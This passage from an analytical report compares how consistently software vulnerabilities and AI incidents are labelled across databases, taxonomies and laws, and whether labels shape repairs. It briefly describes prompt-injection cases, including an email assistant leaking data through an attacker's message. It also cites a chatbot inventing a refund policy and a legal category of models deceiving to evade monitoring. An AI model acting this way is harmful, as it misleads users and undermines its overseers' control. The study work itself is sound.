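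In the last example, which involves prompt injection, text in an untrusted document could make an AI model produce a script. The application displayed the script without sanitizing it, so the user's browser would run it. The organization that issued the record correctly labelled this as cross-site scripting. NVD added CWE-77, command injection, although the flaw involved no operating-system command.

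Ambiguous words may cause some of these errors. In CVE-2024-42477, a program read past the end of a buffer and leaked the contents of memory. The record was correctly labeled at first, but three days later an NVD analysis added "memory leak", which in CWE means failing to release memory after use. Summers gives "memory leak" as an example of a phrase with several definitions. A mix-up between the two meanings seems likely here, though Nong and colleagues don't explain why analysts chose particular labels.

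Every vulnerability in the audit already had a patch, so a wrong label had not prevented the repair. A wrong label can still mislead people who use the record later. Someone who searched for CWE-323 to build a detector for nonce reuse, or to count how often it happens, would miss CVE-2026-26014.

### Disagreement between organizations

Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities*, compared NVD's CWE labels with those in Red Hat's own vulnerability database. The two databases had different labels for 44.3% of the CVEs that both had labelled. Many more CVEs could not be compared, because 25% of those in NVD and 42% of those in Red Hat's database had no CWE label. Alfasi and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the fact that NVD considers every vulnerable product, while Red Hat considers only its own.

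In their one worked example, the labels differ in specificity. NVD labeled CVE-2023-38545 as CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, while Red Hat labeled it as CWE-119, the broader class for operations outside the bounds of a buffer. Either label would lead a programmer to the same check. The 44.3% figure includes such pairs on the same terms as pairs of unrelated labels, so it doesn't measure how often the two organizations understood a flaw differently.

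A measure that gives credit for near misses would help. *A Hierarchical Scoring System for Evaluating Automated CVE-to-CWE Assignments* proposes one for automated tools. It takes the chosen label and the correct one, adds all the ancestors of each, and compares the two sets. Precision is the share of the chosen set that is also in the correct set, recall is the share of the correct set that the chosen set covers, and the score combines them:

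F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct label is a base with a class and a pillar above it. An analyst who picks the class is scored on the class and the pillar. Both are correct, so precision is 1, but they are only two of the three correct entries, so recall is 2/3 and F is 0.8. A label under a different pillar scores 0. This scoring is fairer than exact matching, but closeness in the hierarchy is an imperfect guide to repairs because MITRE did not consider mitigation when it arranged the Research view.

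Some mismatches come from NVD's labeling rules rather than anyone's judgment. NVD mostly uses a simplified list of about 130 weakness types, and when a precise label is not on the list, NVD may use the nearest broader type that is. NVD also grades CNAs on how often their labels match its own. NVD's *CWE Statistics for SEC Consult Vulnerability Lab as of 10/22/2024* (2024) covers three vulnerabilities, and the company's labels matched NVD's for two of them. For the third, NVD noted "More specific CWE option available". The company's match rate was therefore 66.7%, which put it in the lowest of three bands.

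NVD is not always a better judge than the CNA, although grading CNAs against NVD assumes it is. In the outside login example, the CNA had already supplied the label that fits the evidence, "improper authentication", and NVD added "missing authentication". This case and the command injection case support Summers's view that CNAs are better placed to choose labels, but they are only two cases, and Nong and colleagues do not report how often the CNA was right when it disagreed with NVD.

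### Agreement between people

In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) studied real code inspections at a German company developing a data analysis program. The two inspectors in each pair searched the code separately and sorted the defects they found into types such as documentation, interface and checking before comparing notes. One pair reached a kappa of 0.66 on the 99 defects that both inspectors had found, and the other reached 0.82 on 41. El Emam and Wieczorek treat a kappa above 0.6 as good agreement.

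These were ordinary defects rather than security flaws, and documentation problems were the most common type. A missing comment is probably easier to recognize than the root cause of a vulnerability. Also, only about a quarter of the defects were found by both members of a pair, although a simulation suggested that agreement on the others would almost always stay above 0.6.

The first pair tended to confuse "data" defects with "assignment" defects, and merging the two types raised the pair's kappa from 0.66 to 0.73. But merging can also make a label less useful. If the two analysts who sorted flaws into "input handling" and "excess privilege" merged those categories, they would agree every time, but the label would no longer help anyone choose between adding a filter and narrowing permissions.

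Discussion can raise agreement without merging categories. *A Fly in the Ointment* (2022) describes two experts who classified weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Their kappa was 0.60 after the first tenth of the data. They discussed their differences at intervals, and kappa rose to 0.75, then 0.82, and finally above 0.90. A single security team could do the same, but it would be much harder for the CVE program, which had 458 CNAs in 40 countries by mid-2025.

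Agreement is also high when the question is simple. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), two people judged whether each weakness on a short list of CWEs was present in a set of programs, and they reached a kappa of 0.962. Their task resembles the yes-or-no tests that Bishop proposed. Choosing one label from more than 900 is a different task, and an analyst may not have long to do it. Nong and colleagues timed three people with security knowledge, who took a median of 4.2 minutes per vulnerability.

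People can disagree even on a yes-or-no question if it is vague. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) reports that two researchers with security experience read 361 comments in which programmers had admitted to shortcuts, and reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a comment could indicate a security flaw. Consequences are not necessarily easier to agree on than causes. In *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023), pairs of analysts, mostly students, classified attacks and flaws in the software supply chain. Their kappa for the impacts of these failures was also 0.34, even though they had trained until they agreed consistently.

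There is less direct evidence about people choosing freely from the whole CWE catalogue. For *FORGE* (2025), two researchers independently mapped smart-contract flaws to CWE, but the reported agreement of 0.87, on a scale similar to kappa, is between an automated tool and the researchers. In complex cases, the researchers tended to choose more specific entries than the tool did. General labels can make agreement look better than it is. *VulInstruct* (2025) found that a language model used as a judge accepted partial matches more readily when the reference label was broad. The second model in the audit might have done the same, which would have moved some errors into the "overlap" row.

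### Severity scores

A severity score mostly affects how soon an organization fixes a flaw, whereas a weakness label is more likely to affect which fix it chooses. Severity scores are still a useful comparison because researchers have tested whether one person scores the same flaw the same way twice. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgments about a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. For common types of flaw, respondents disagreed about how close an attacker had to be, whether a victim had to do anything, and whether the attack could affect other components. Microsoft and NVD disagreed on the last of these in the Copilot case.

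Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person rated four vulnerabilities, so the share of ratings that changed may be much lower. If each rating had an independent one-in-four chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68). Wunder and colleagues found that inconsistency had more to do with the system's metrics than with the evaluators' experience or knowledge of the documentation. This suggests that clearer definitions would help more than hiring more experienced analysts.

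Organizations disagree about severity too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared CNAs' severity scores with NVD's. For 73% of the CNAs, the median vulnerability differed from NVD on at least one of the eight judgments. Some differences were legitimate. A Linux distribution that turns on an extra security feature by default can reasonably give a flaw a lower score than the project that wrote the code.

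Zhang and colleagues also tested whether organizations that disagree on a flaw's CWE label tend to disagree on its severity. The odds of a different severity assessment were about 17% higher when the two organizations' CWE labels differed or one was missing. The difference is small, and the figure combines missing labels with conflicting ones. An unclear report could also produce both disagreements, so we can't conclude that the label influenced the severity score.

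Measured agreement may rise in future simply because fewer organizations give a second opinion. NVD no longer routinely duplicates CNAs' scores, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that NVD will reanalyse a modified record only if the change materially affects its data. When Zhang and colleagues assumed that NVD agreed with every score it had not replaced, the share of CNAs whose median vulnerability differed from NVD fell from 73% to 48%.

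### Which disagreements would change a fix

Most of the disagreements in the audit probably would not lead to a very different repair. In the overlap cases, one label is usually a broader or narrower version of the other, so the main change is in how specific the advice is. A very broad label, such as "improper input validation", may be correct but can still leave a developer to work out which input to check, and for what.

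The confirmed errors are more serious, because about 80% of them put the flaw in a different family of weaknesses from the one the evidence supports. That is roughly 350 vulnerabilities, or 2.2% of the sample. Most of the mistakes occurred only once, so a rule that swaps one label for another would correct few of them. The 990 defensible alternatives could matter as much, because they include cases where one label describes the cause and the other the result. If all 990 would also change the repair, the share of the sample affected would be nearly 9%. Both figures are rough, since the audit did not test what developers would do with the competing labels.

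Even the higher figure may miss the kind of disagreement that matters most for AI systems. An audit like this would probably accept either of the email assistant's CWE labels, although one points to a filter and the other to narrower permissions. The error rate can therefore be low even when labels regularly lead developers to different fixes.

Even when analysts agree on a label, they may not agree on the fix. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of applications that act on an AI model's decisions, gives two examples of CWE-863, incorrect authorization. In one, a list of approved actions is too broad, so some actions skip a check by the model. In the other, the application accepts the model's verdict where a human was supposed to give approval. A developer would fix the first by shortening the list and the second by requiring human approval. Conversely, CWE has separate entries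 for failing to check that a model's answer is of the right type and failing to check that its probabilities add up to one. The developer fixes both by validating the model's response, so choosing the wrong entry would probably do little harm.

People sometimes disagree about whether a report describes a vulnerability at all. *A Systematic Analysis of Debated Vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database* (Elder and Williams, 2019) examined 53 such disputes, about 90% of which the software's own maintainers had started. In one, a reporter claimed that code could escape from virtualenv, a tool that keeps Python projects separate, and others replied that it was never meant to be a security barrier. Maintainers planned to change the code in 22 of the disputes and to change nothing in 23. In the rest, they planned to change the documentation or treated the report as a feature request.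 Many maintainers were evidently willing to change the code even though they rejected the label.

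## AI incident databases: what they classify and how consistently

People who classify AI incidents can rarely check their labels against patches or vulnerable code, as Nong and colleagues could with NVD's labels. They work mostly from news reports, and reporters can usually describe the harm but seldom know why the system failed or what its developer changed afterwards. The main AI incident databases therefore contain far more information about harm than about causes or repairs.

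### Where the cases come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled partly on CVE. Members of the public submit reports, mostly from the news, and human editors group them into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the editors accept alleged harms as well as near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Dangers that have not yet caused harm go on a separate list of "issues". Editors can also find it hard to decide how many incidents a case contains. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. AIID has one entry for this, although it is unclear when the incident began and each family could arguably have its own entry.

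The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with much less human labor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify the events about AI as incidents if they led to harm, hazards if they plausibly could, or unrelated to either. Another model fills in the type of harm, its severity and other details from three of the articles about each event. The OECD does not verify the articles' claims.

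AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and its model writes the event's details when the event first enters the monitor. If a company takes a month to find out why its system failed, the explanation will come too late to be added to the event or reflected in its details. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, if at all.

The third collection, AIAAIC, covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies" and has the loosest criteria for inclusion. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to two of its entries, one on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data center and one on industrial waste from a Microsoft data center. No AI application caused either problem. These cases would still be useful to someone studying the environmental harms of AI, but not to a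 developer looking for flaws to repair.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the reports in AIID and has no cases of its own. The July 2026 database sizes below come from an updated version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents. The AIAAIC figures come from Agarwal and Nene.

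| Collection | What it accepts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | More than 1,500 entries (July 2026) |
| AIM | Harm, and events that could plausibly lead to harm | More than 16,600 entries (July 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public events that cause or could cause harm, and wider controversies | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AIID's incidents | Same cases as AIID |

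These totals are a poor measure of how often AI systems fail. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that news-based databases favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and that a single entry can stand for one victim or for thousands. When they searched AIID for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the number of cases behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, probably because three of the new entries each combined multiple cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. They also estimated that chatbot use had grown faster than the harm, so each conversation had become safer, which a manager who set a repair budget by the number of entries would have missed.

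### What the taxonomies record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lets outside groups apply their own taxonomies to its incidents. The best-known harm-based taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET's annotators first separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. They also record whether the harm has happened or might happen.

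The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies incidents by cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, ask annotators to record what the system was for, how its developers built it and which technical fault led to the harm, and to mark each answer as "known" or only "potential". In their worked example, a machine translation failure, the goal is obvious from the news reports. To work out the method, the annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and asks experts how such systems usually work, then finds a likely cause in much the same way. This is a sensible way to use thin evidence, but a wrong guess about one translation system could influence the label given to the next.

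By late 2022, Pittaras and McGregor had applied GMF to 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database. About 49% of the labels were known and 51% potential. The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes, so causes also made up 51% of all labels. Most of the potential labels may well have been causes, since Pittaras and McGregor say that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. But some methods must have been uncertain too, so the matching percentages may be a coincidence.

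MIT's AI Risk Repository supplies two more taxonomies. According to the AI Incident Database, the causal taxonomy classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Despite its name, it does not identify the flaw that led to an incident. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

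A simple case shows how little these schemes have in common. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, cite an AIID incident in which Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. An annotator who followed the definitions would probably choose labels like these, though AIID's own labels may differ:

| Taxonomy | Probable labels | What they leave out |
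|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm that has occurred, financial loss | Why the chatbot gave a false answer |
| GMF | Goal: answer customers' questions (known). Method: language model (potential). Cause: invented information (potential) | Who lost what, and why nothing outside the model caught the error |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The flaw and the harm |
| MIT domain | Misinformation, or AI system failures and limitations | Which part of the system failed, and how much harm it did |

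The airline could have trained the chatbot to answer more accurately, which is a model-level defense. It could also have made the chatbot answer refund questions only by displaying the official policy, which is an architectural defense. The CSET and MIT labels are compatible with both. The GMF label fits the model-level defense slightly better, because it describes a fault in what the model wrote. Pittaras and McGregor do allow for faults in a system's design, but the two causes they give as examples both concern the model and its data: concept drift, in which the world stops resembling the training data, and distributional bias, in which the data represent some groups badly.

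Newer proposals include more detail about the surrounding system. Bieringer and colleagues ask who had access to the model and its data, which defenses were in place, and whether the attack targeted only the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation as a field that classifies causes at several levels, from the organization down to the individual error. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the paper's framework for AI agents includes the tools an agent could use and any prompt injection it encountered. Applying the framework requires the agent's activity logs, which a news report will not contain. Under such a scheme, the email assistant's record would include both the attacker's message and the assistant's ability to send mail.

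### Agreement between people

An AI incident often gets several labels at once, so researchers tend to measure agreement with the Jaccard index. It divides the number of labels that both people chose by the number that at least one of them chose:

Jaccard index = labels chosen by both / labels chosen by either

Suppose one analyst tags the email assistant's leak "prompt injection", "data leak" and "email", and another tags it "prompt injection", "data leak" and "excess privilege". They share two of the four distinct labels, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. The index weights every label equally, even though "excess privilege" is the one most likely to change the repair. Unlike kappa, it also does not correct for chance agreement, so equal values of the two measures do not indicate equal agreement.

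Bieringer and colleagues had three people tag five incidents with their security taxonomy. The agreement index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. Two people who use the same number of labels score 0.71 when they share about five labels in six. This is encouraging, but the sample was tiny and all three people had helped write the taxonomy. They disagreed most about harm, even though news reports describe harm better than other aspects of an incident, so good evidence was evidently not enough to produce agreement. Two of the three also had much less background in this area than the third.

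MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also reports difficulty classifying incidents consistently. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents from the same reports. The MIT team measured their agreement on severity with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so rating a harm 1 instead of 4 counts nine times as much as rating it 2 instead of 3. Kappa was only 0.31 for the severity of harm, even with this allowance for near misses, and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act.

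Paeth and colleagues report that CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, which reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. They attribute some of the remaining variation to annotators' personal and cultural experience.

Engineers can agree on the causes of failures in their own AI service. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of services that run AI models into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A second labelling of 31 of the failures matched the first with a kappa of 0.89. The sample was small, and agreement is much easier with four categories than with CWE's hundreds. Still, the engineers were far more consistent on causes than the MIT reviewers were on severity.

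### Classification by language models

Human annotators had labeled only part of AIID by 2024. Of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Language models can label every incident, and the MIT tracker began as a proof of concept for this. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* says the tool processed the full set of reports. It is unclear how reliable the resulting labels are.

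In an early test, Bieringer and colleagues had ChatGPT classify incidents from AIID, and its Jaccard index with the human coders was only around 0.55. They concluded that language models should only support human annotators. Recent models do much better. In the 2026 MIT pilot, the team compared eight models' labels with those the two reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity, domain and cause, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the team clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human baseline on all five of the tracker's taxonomies.

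This result is weaker than it sounds because the team developed the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it used for the final score. The team acknowledges this and plans to hold back some incidents for future checks. The baseline is also low. It measures how well two reviewers agreed before discussing their labels, while the models were scored against the labels the reviewers settled on together, which probably contained fewer individual errors. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident view*, the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which for severity could mean a kappa of 0.31.

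The causal taxonomy was the easiest for the models to apply, but one part of it, timing, requires hardly any judgment. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* shows only 2% of incidents as arising before deployment, so a model that always answered "after deployment" would get the timing right almost every time. The pilot scored this taxonomy by exact matches and did not correct for chance.

Popchanovska and colleagues ran a larger test, which covered responses to incidents rather than their causes. Two people each labelled 300 records with up to five of 32 response types. They chose identical sets of labels for only 81 records, and their Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between sets, was 0.66. The language model, GPT-5-mini, had a Jaccard index of 0.76 with one person and 0.81 with the other. Kappa was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each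 of them.

The model agreed with each person more than the people agreed with each other. That can happen if each person makes different mistakes and the model makes fewer. But the people read lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had already extracted, rather than the original articles, and this may have made its later choices look natural. When another model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles, it found 87% of them faithful.

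Two other studies show how much a model's agreement with human labels depends on what it is asked to classify. *RiskNet* (2026) used a model to decide whether news articles described an AI risk incident, and compared its answers with human labels on 2,000 articles. About 96% of the articles the model selected did describe one, and it found 97% of those that did. Deciding whether to include a case is evidently easier than deciding what kind of case it is. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model had to identify which work tasks an incident involved. Its agreement with two researchers' consensus labels rose from a kappa of 0.76 to 0.97 after the researchers refined its instructions. Both figures come from the same 100 incidents, so the second probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

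*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes how three language models produced OWASP's counts by independently assigning each incident to one of 20 entries or marking it out of scope. The analysis treats agreement among all three as a sign of confidence, but warns that its counts for social harms are less reliable than those for security flaws. The 342 incidents behind the social harm counts came from AIAAIC as news summaries. When a summary omits the cause, all three models have to guess it, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the classification is correct.

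### How this compares with CWE

CWE is a single catalogue that focuses on causes, whereas annotators of AI incidents choose among several taxonomies and work from news reports that contain more about harm than about causes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) argues that existing AI taxonomies cannot inform prevention because they include too little about the factors that contribute to incidents. It proposes another taxonomy, built from 202 cases, that adds causes and responsible parties.

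Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can usefully apply several taxonomies at once because they answer different questions. They say inconsistent legal definitions, by contrast, cause real trouble because a definition determines who has to report. The case for several taxonomies is persuasive, since a hospital deciding whether to keep using a diagnostic tool needs to know how patients were harmed, while the tool's developer needs to know what went wrong. Bishop made a similar case for software when he gave up the idea that a vulnerability should have only one class.

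Studying which causes lead to which harms by combining the CSET and GMF taxonomies requires incidents labelled under both. If annotators had chosen their cases independently in 2024, only about 54 incidents would have had both kinds of label (214 × 188 / 750), which is very few for such a study. Machine labelling could cover the remaining incidents, but it cannot supply causes that the reports leave out.

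CWE also gives advice on fixing many of the weaknesses it lists. MIT keeps its taxonomy of mitigations separate from its taxonomies of risks, and according to Popchanovska and colleagues, it has called for a systematic mapping between the two. Until that mapping exists, a developer who learns that an incident is classified as "misinformation" still has to look elsewhere for a remedy.

An outsider's classification of an AI incident, like the second Copilot label, will often come too late to influence how the company fixes the problem. It could still influence another developer who consults the database later, which fits AIID's purpose of preventing repeat incidents.

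### What the law counts as an incident

The AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to report incidents to the authorities, but they define these incidents quite differently. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
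- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a harm-based list. Mengesha and colleagues note that the duty covers "high-risk" AI systems and general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and that the definition omits many harms most people would call serious.

SB 53 applies only to a few developers of the most advanced models. Its "critical safety incidents" are:

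- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to elicit it, to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers must normally report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition. An earlier version would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The act takes effect in January 2027.

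California's categories give more of a hint about what needs fixing than the EU's do. Theft of model weights suggests a need for better security, while deception by a model suggests a problem with its training, its monitoring or both. But the categories are very broad, and the cases should be rare. The Air Canada incident would almost certainly not qualify under any of these laws.

### Whether the records include the fix

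Neither AIID nor AIAAIC had a field for an incident's cause when Agarwal and Nene compared their structures. AIID's basic record covered the title, description, date, alleged developer and deployer, and the parties harmed. GMF adds a cause for some incidents, but neither GMF nor any of the tracker's five taxonomies records repairs. Even Bieringer and colleagues' detailed security form, which became the basis for an industry reporting standard, covers the defenses in place at the time but not what the organization changed afterwards.

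Popchanovska and colleagues list responses among AIAAIC's fields and mitigation actions among AIM's. They also took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and had GPT-5-mini extract every action that followed the incident. The model found no actions in 2,803 of the articles, or 29%. The share was 5% in AIID, 18% in AIAAIC and 35% in AIM. Some of these articles may not have described an AI incident, since the model gave the same output in that case. Because they used only one article per entry, they would also miss repairs reported later.

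The recorded responses were seldom engineering repairs. The most common was an investigation, which shows that somebody looked for a cause but not what they found or changed. Legal or regulatory action appeared in a third to 45% of the classified records, depending on the database. Popchanovska and colleagues expect this pattern, because journalists cover lawsuits and fines, while companies usually record retraining, engineering fixes and monitoring changes only in internal documents. The researchers did not check whether companies carried out the actions they announced.

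The categories would not show whether organizations chose model-level or architectural defenses even if the articles were complete. "System and feature restrictions" sounds architectural but includes both kinds. In one example, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers questions about personal challenges, which is a change in the model's behavior, and added reminders to take breaks, which is a change to the product around it. Court-ordered compensation, as in the Air Canada case, gets one label for the legal action and another for the payment, but neither label shows whether the airline repaired the chatbot, replaced it or left it alone.

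Official report forms include better questions about causes. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main ones. In the European Commission's template, reporters first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive root cause in the final report. In the OECD's common reporting framework, they state from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. They can also select specific categories, such as human error and overreliance, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The distinction between model and system failures is close to the one between model-level and architectural defenses, though it concerns where the failure occurred, not what anyone did about it.

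According to Bieringer and colleagues, the AI Act also requires providers, at least those of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to report "possible corrective measures", and the accompanying code of practice covers root causes. The American laws are less clear. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act specify which events developers must report but do not mention root causes or corrective action, and Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of forms does not cover either law.

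Researchers may not see the answers in any case. Mengesha and colleagues found no public disclosure requirement in the two American laws, and no EU requirement to combine the reports or share them publicly. Final reports under the AI Act could contain an incident's harm, root cause and corrective measure together. None of the public databases reliably records all three. Researchers need a record of the fix to test whether it is linked to the incident's label. With access to the final reports, they could at least check whether companies that blamed the model repaired it, and whether those that blamed the surrounding system changed its permissions or added checks.

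## Experiments and interviews: does the category change the remedy people choose?

Researchers can work around gaps in public records by giving people different descriptions of the same failure and comparing the remedies they choose. Most of the relevant work concerns construction sites, hospitals and ordinary software, where researchers have studied how people choose remedies for much longer than in AI.

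### What accident investigators look for

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) reviewed eight manuals for accident investigators and argued that each contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. Investigators who follow a manual find the kinds of causes its model covers, and these typically become the problems the organization sets out to fix. In the case of the email assistant, investigators using a form that covered only how the attacker's text got past the filter would find a cause involving the filter, and the organization would probably improve the filter.

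Manuals show what organizations tell investigators to look for, but investigators may do something else. All eight manuals used the same general type of model, in which causes combine along a chain, so Lundberg and colleagues could not compare the fixes that followed from different models. Their claim about fixes is plausible, but they did not measure the effect.

The same researchers then interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from several fields and published the results in 2010 as *What you find is not always what you fix*. According to a summary by Hutchinson, the investigators believed they fixed what they found, but their accounts suggested otherwise. Some lacked time or money, or could not speak to people outside their company. Managers did not always welcome criticism. Some investigators recommended remedies they already knew how to carry out, or that the organization was already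 considering. One rule for ending an investigation was to stop after identifying about five fixes.

Many investigations also stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those with a practical remedy. In such cases the remedy influences which cause goes into the report, the reverse of what Lundberg and colleagues argued in 2009. An interview study cannot show how often this happens or how much each constraint matters. None of the 22 interviewees mentioned poor investigation methods as a constraint, so a better taxonomy would not have solved the problems they described.

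Investigators may also give remedies less attention than causes. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that the stage of working out recommendations was brief and poorly supported.

*One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares how three organizations with different duties investigated the same death. In 2010, staff at a Swedish university hospital moved a patient recovering from heart surgery to another intensive care unit because beds were running short, and a nurse later found the patient lifeless. The hospital investigated for four months and wrote 14 pages. The healthcare regulator took 24 months, and the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81 pages. All three attributed the death to departures from normal practice that happened shortly before it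 and close to the patient. This is only one case, but it suggests that an investigator with different duties will not necessarily find a different kind of cause. Wrigstad and colleagues think the three organizations shared a widespread way of explaining accidents, which would fit the argument about manuals.

### One accident, three reports

Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, tested how a report affects its readers. They recruited 93 employees of three construction companies and randomly gave each person one of three reports about the same accident. A fitter had knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt, and the tool fell 16 meters through a gap in the scaffolding. It landed about three meters from another crew but injured nobody.

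The first report was the company's own, with the names changed. It described events in order and focused on what the workers had failed to do, such as attaching lanyards to their tools. The second analyzed the strengths and weaknesses of the work, including the briefing, equipment and surroundings. The third gave each person's account in their own words. Heraghty and colleagues asked every reader for three corrective actions.

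Readers of the first report aimed 28% of their recommendations at the people involved, for example by retraining or disciplining them, compared with 8% for readers of the second report and 5% for readers of the third. Only readers of the first report recommended punishment, and just four times. The statistical test appears to treat all 295 classified recommendations as independent, although each reader made about three. But even if each reader's recommendations were only as informative as a single one, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

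The wording may not have caused the difference, because the reports also contained different facts. Heraghty and colleagues wrote the second and third reports themselves and included background that the original omitted. They acknowledge that this background may have influenced readers, but point out that a report's style naturally affects which facts its author includes. Incident forms also affect which facts are included. If a form has no field for the email assistant's permissions, the next developer might not learn from it that the assistant could send mail.

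A cleaner test would change only one word. Heraghty and colleagues describe an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky in which people read about a city with rising crime. Readers were more likely to propose law enforcement when the text called crime a "beast", and social reform when it called crime a "virus". But these metaphors are vivid, and a dry catalogue name such as "improper neutralization" may have much less influence.

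The construction experiment also shows little about how strong the remedies were. Even readers of the first report aimed 72% of their recommendations at the system, but that category could include rewriting a document or discussing the accident once. Unlike the Swedish investigators, the readers also had no budget to keep to and no manager to satisfy.

### Security prompts and checklists

A category could also influence repairs by helping developers notice a flaw in the first place. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review 160 lines of Java code with two security flaws. One flaw wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break. Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to four sets of instructions:

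| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security issues, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security issues, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who received security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found at least one flaw tripled from 24% to 72%, which is still a very large increase.

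The checklists made no significant difference, even when every item was relevant to the code. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of 10 or 15 percentage points. But some reviewers' explanations suggest why a more specific category might not help. Several who missed the MD5 flaw even with a checklist said they lacked the knowledge to recognize it, and one had considered MD5 a good choice. A checklist can remind reviewers to check the algorithm, but they still have to know which algorithms are safe. A few people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

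This experiment measured whether people found flaws and did not ask them to choose repairs. Braz and colleagues also describe a study in which Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to write code for storing passwords, and told half of them to make it secure. Of the students told to do this, 12 achieved some level of security, while nobody in the other half stored the passwords securely. Telling people that security matters can therefore change the code they write. A CWE label is much more specific, but the checklist results give little reason to expect the extra detail to have a similarly large effect.

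### Giving the label to a repair model

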